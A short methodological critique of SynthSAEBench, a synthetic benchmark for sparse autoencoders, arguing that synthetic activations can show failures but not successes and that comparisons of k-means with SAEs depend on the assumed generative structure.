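Synthetic data can show that a measure fails, but it can't prove that the measure works on a language model. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a direction, which leaves out structures such as the ring of months in Mistral-7B. Its hierarchies and correlations are simplified, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap. The paper also warns of "unknown unknowns", properties of real activations that nobody has thought to include.

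The paper calls its benchmark a lower bound, arguing that an SAE design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data is easier than real activations in every important respect. The paper estimates that its synthetic features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma-2-2B has far fewer features than that, they could be easier to separate than the synthetic ones.

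Comparing clusters with SAEs on synthetic data has a more basic problem. The result depends heavily on the structure the researcher assumed when generating the activations, which is one of the things the comparison is supposed to test. Each synthetic activation here is a sum of about 34 features, so the mean of a cluster will usually mix several of them, and k-means would do badly on the direction score at any realistic K. Data drawn from separate clusters would favour k-means just as strongly as this data favours SAEs.
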